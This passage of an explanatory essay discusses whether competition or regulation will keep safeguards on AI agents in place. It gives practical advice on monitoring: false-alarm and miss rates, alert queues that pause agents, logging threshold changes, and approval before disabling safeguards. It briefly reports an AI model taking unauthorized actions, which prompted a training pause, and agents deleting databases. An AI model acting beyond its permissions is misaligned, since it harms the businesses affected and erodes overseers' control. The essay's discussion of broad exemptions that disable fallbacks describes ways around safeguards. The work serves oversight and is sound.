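One view is that developers will drop any safeguard that drives customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The next version of Claude intervened much less. Customers can easily switch models, while much of the harm from misuse falls on people who have no say in the choice. However, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed some releases and paused some training for safety reasons, though neither is stopping.

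The opposing view is that customers, regulators and courts will keep oversight in place. A business whose agent deletes its database bears the loss itself, so it has good reason to want a check. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Regulators can also penalize too little caution, as California's DMV did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Liability would have a similar effect if courts made developers pay for harm to outsiders, but for AI agents that is still largely a prediction.

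Both views can be right about different safeguards. If operators weigh AI safeguards the way they weigh machine guards, whether they keep one depends on who bears the harm. Checks that protect the customer's own files and money should survive competition, provided they don't interrupt too often. Checks that protect strangers, such as the owners of websites that an agent visits or the victims of a cyberattack, are more likely to need outside pressure. Anthropic's wider margin for cybersecurity is evidence that a developer may keep such a check voluntarily. But one company's choice over a few months is weak evidence of what its rivals will do, or of what it will do itself when a competitor's model is equally good and refuses less.

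Competition also rewards a developer as much for loosening a classifier's threshold as for improving the classifier, because customers see fewer interruptions either way. Customers rarely have the information they would need to tell which change the developer made.

### Practical advice for overseeing agents

Developers should publish takeover rates together with false-alarm and miss rates, and state the sample, date and unit. The unit matters because a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per checked action gives a session of 100 such actions a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm. Developers should report rates for specialists, such as chemists and security researchers, separately from the average. They should measure miss rates on test cases they did not use to build the classifier.

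The San Francisco blackout showed that anyone who relies on people to answer alerts should plan for many at once. According to Fortune, OpenAI's monitoring alerts staff to worrying activity and automatically pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert within 30 minutes. If ten people are on duty and each alert takes one person 15 minutes, they can resolve 20 within the 30 minutes. If a faulty update to a shared tool makes 100 agents raise alerts at the same time, 80 of them will pause. That is safer than letting them continue, but it could halt a lot of work. The team needs extra staff on call, a way to group identical alerts so that one decision can settle all 100, and a way to stop new agents from starting until the queue clears.

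Operators should log every change to a threshold, an approval rule or the list of blocked actions, with the reason and the evidence for it. They should also log model updates, because a new model can change the takeover rate even when the rules stay the same. Without such a log, nobody can tell whether a drop in takeovers came from a better agent, a better classifier or a broader exemption. An exemption can be so broad that it effectively disables the fallback, as with broad shell rules in Claude Code. The software sets aside the broadest of these rules when a session enters auto mode, which is a sensible default for other agents too.

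Someone other than the person using the agent should approve disabling a safeguard, because the user saves time while others may bear the harm. Claude Code lets administrators set a default mode for a whole organization. An exemption should cover a named task or an isolated environment and expire on a set date. Tightening a safeguard should need no approval. Approval to disable one has to be quick, or people will look for ways to avoid asking. A burdensome approval process can also leave a poor setting in place, as happened with the oversized stop zones around robots.

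Most importantly, operators should reserve human review for decisions that people will actually examine. A user can review the plan before work starts and approve the few irreversible steps, such as a payment or a deletion, while a classifier handles routine commands. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.
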